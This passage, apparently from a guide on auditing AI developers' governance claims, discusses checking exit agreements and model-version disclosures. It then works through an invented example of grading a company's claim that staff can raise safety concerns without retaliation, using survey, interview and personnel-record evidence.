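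The check on exit agreements would have exposed OpenAI's old ones at once, because the company required them of everyone who left. It also has a good chance of finding rarer clauses. If one leaver in ten had signed a restrictive agreement, the chance that a random sample of 15 would include at least one is:

1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 79%

Google DeepMind's answer to the question about model versions shows why an assessor needs more than the ticked box. The company ticked the option for developers that changed the model after testing but described all the changes in their documentation. In a comment, it added that the changes were very minor and that the model card summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro had not mentioned them. Google reasoned that its fuller report on the previous model, 3.0 Pro, met the standard, and that 3.1 Pro was not a new flagship for this purpose. This may be reasonable, but someone who counted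 only the boxes would miss it. The same answer also appears under OpenAI's name in the institute's published table, presumably by mistake, so an assessor should confirm answers with the company.

Sometimes a company has no record because nobody has used the rule. The assessor should then grade only the rule's text and, if possible, run a drill. A lack of reports can also mean that people are afraid to file them, as it can in aviation.

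Companies could make their answers easier to check by publishing figures on their whistleblowing systems. The Future of Life Institute notes that large companies such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year. Reporting how many complaints a company received, how long it took to close them and what it changed as a result would give outsiders some evidence that the system is used.

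### Can staff raise concerns without retaliation?

Suppose an AI developer with 2,000 employees says in a questionnaire that staff can raise safety concerns without retaliation, and an assessor checks the claim at the end of 2026. The company and all the figures are invented.

The text of the policy forbids retaliation and meets 17 of the 20 criteria on the assessor's list. The policy has no appeals process, no monitoring after an investigation and no published statistics.

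The company received 24 reports in 2025 and has closed 21 of them (88%). The assessor chose 2025 to leave time to see what happened to the people who reported. Fifteen of them gave their names, and within a year five of those 15 had been fired, lost a project or received a lower performance rating. The same happened to 15% of colleagues in similar jobs, so the assessor would expect about two of the 15. If reporting made no difference, five or more would still be affected by chance about 6% of the time.

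Of the 2,000 staff, 1,300 answered the survey, and 82% of them agreed that they could raise safety concerns without fear. This is above the 70% that the Future of Life Institute suggests as good practice. But among the 90 people whose findings could delay a release, 60 answered and only 33 agreed (55%). Even if all 30 who did not answer had agreed, the share would have been only 70%.

**Interviews.** The assessor picked 20 people at random, 12 of them from this group of 90. Seven of the 12 said they would not use the official channel, while all eight of the others said they would. In separate interviews, four of the 12 described the same director taking people off projects after they objected. Three of the five people who had setbacks after making a report worked for that director.

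**Observation.** The company answered a test report within two days. At a release meeting the assessor attended, an engineer asked for more time and got four extra days.

Averaging these results would hide the problem among the people most likely to discover that a model is dangerous. The policy scored 85%, the company closed 88% of reports, 82% of survey respondents felt safe and 65% of interviewees would use the channel. The average is 80%, which looks like a comfortable pass.

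The assessor should instead split the claim into parts and grade each one.

| Part of the claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The company forbids retaliation | Policy text | Supported |
| It responds to reports | 21 of 24 closed; quick reply to the test | Mostly supported |
| Staff in general feel safe | 82% of survey respondents; all eight interviewees from other teams | Mostly supported |
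| Staff who can delay a release feel safe | 55% of respondents; seven of 12 interviewees would avoid the channel | Not supported |
| People who report suffer no harm | Five setbacks among 15 people, where about two would be normal | In doubt |

The overall grade should be "not supported", because the company made its claim about all staff and it fails for a group that matters a great deal for safety. A short public summary might read:

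> The company forbids retaliation and usually responds to reports. Most staff who answered the survey feel able to raise safety concerns. However, many staff whose findings could delay a release do not feel safe doing so, and the evidence does not support the company's claim for this group. People who made reports under their own names had more setbacks at work than similar colleagues, but the numbers are small and the assessor could not establish the cause.

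The assessor should not write that the company retaliates against staff. People who make reports may already have been in conflict with their managers, and five cases are too few to rule out chance. The public summary should also leave out the director, because four interviewees would be easy to identify. The assessor can ask the board to have someone independent look into that department, if the interviewees agree.

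The company should get a chance to reply before publication. If it can show that two of the five setbacks had nothing to do with the reports, three would remain, which is close to normal. The assessor should then drop the sentence about setbacks, but the overall grade would stay the same because of the survey and the interviews. The good release meeting would not change the grade either, since everyone there knew an outsider was watching.

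A rough estimate of the work is:

| Task | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Reading the policy | 2 |
| Checking reports and personnel records | 9 |
| Running the survey | 6 |
| Interviewing 20 people and writing up notes | 10 |
| Sending the test report and attending a meeting | 3 |
| Writing the result and handling the company's reply | 5 |
| **Total** | **35** |

Two people could check a first claim in about two months, including a month for survey answers to arrive. Checking further claims would take less time, because the same survey and interviews can cover several.

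The assessor also needs the log of reports, a staff list for choosing interviewees, and access to a release meeting. An outside analyst should match the reports to personnel records and replace names with codes. If the company refuses any of this, the assessor should state what the company refused and mark the affected parts of the claim as unchecked. Someone with only the company's public documents can do the first two days of work but should conclude only that the company has a policy against retaliation.
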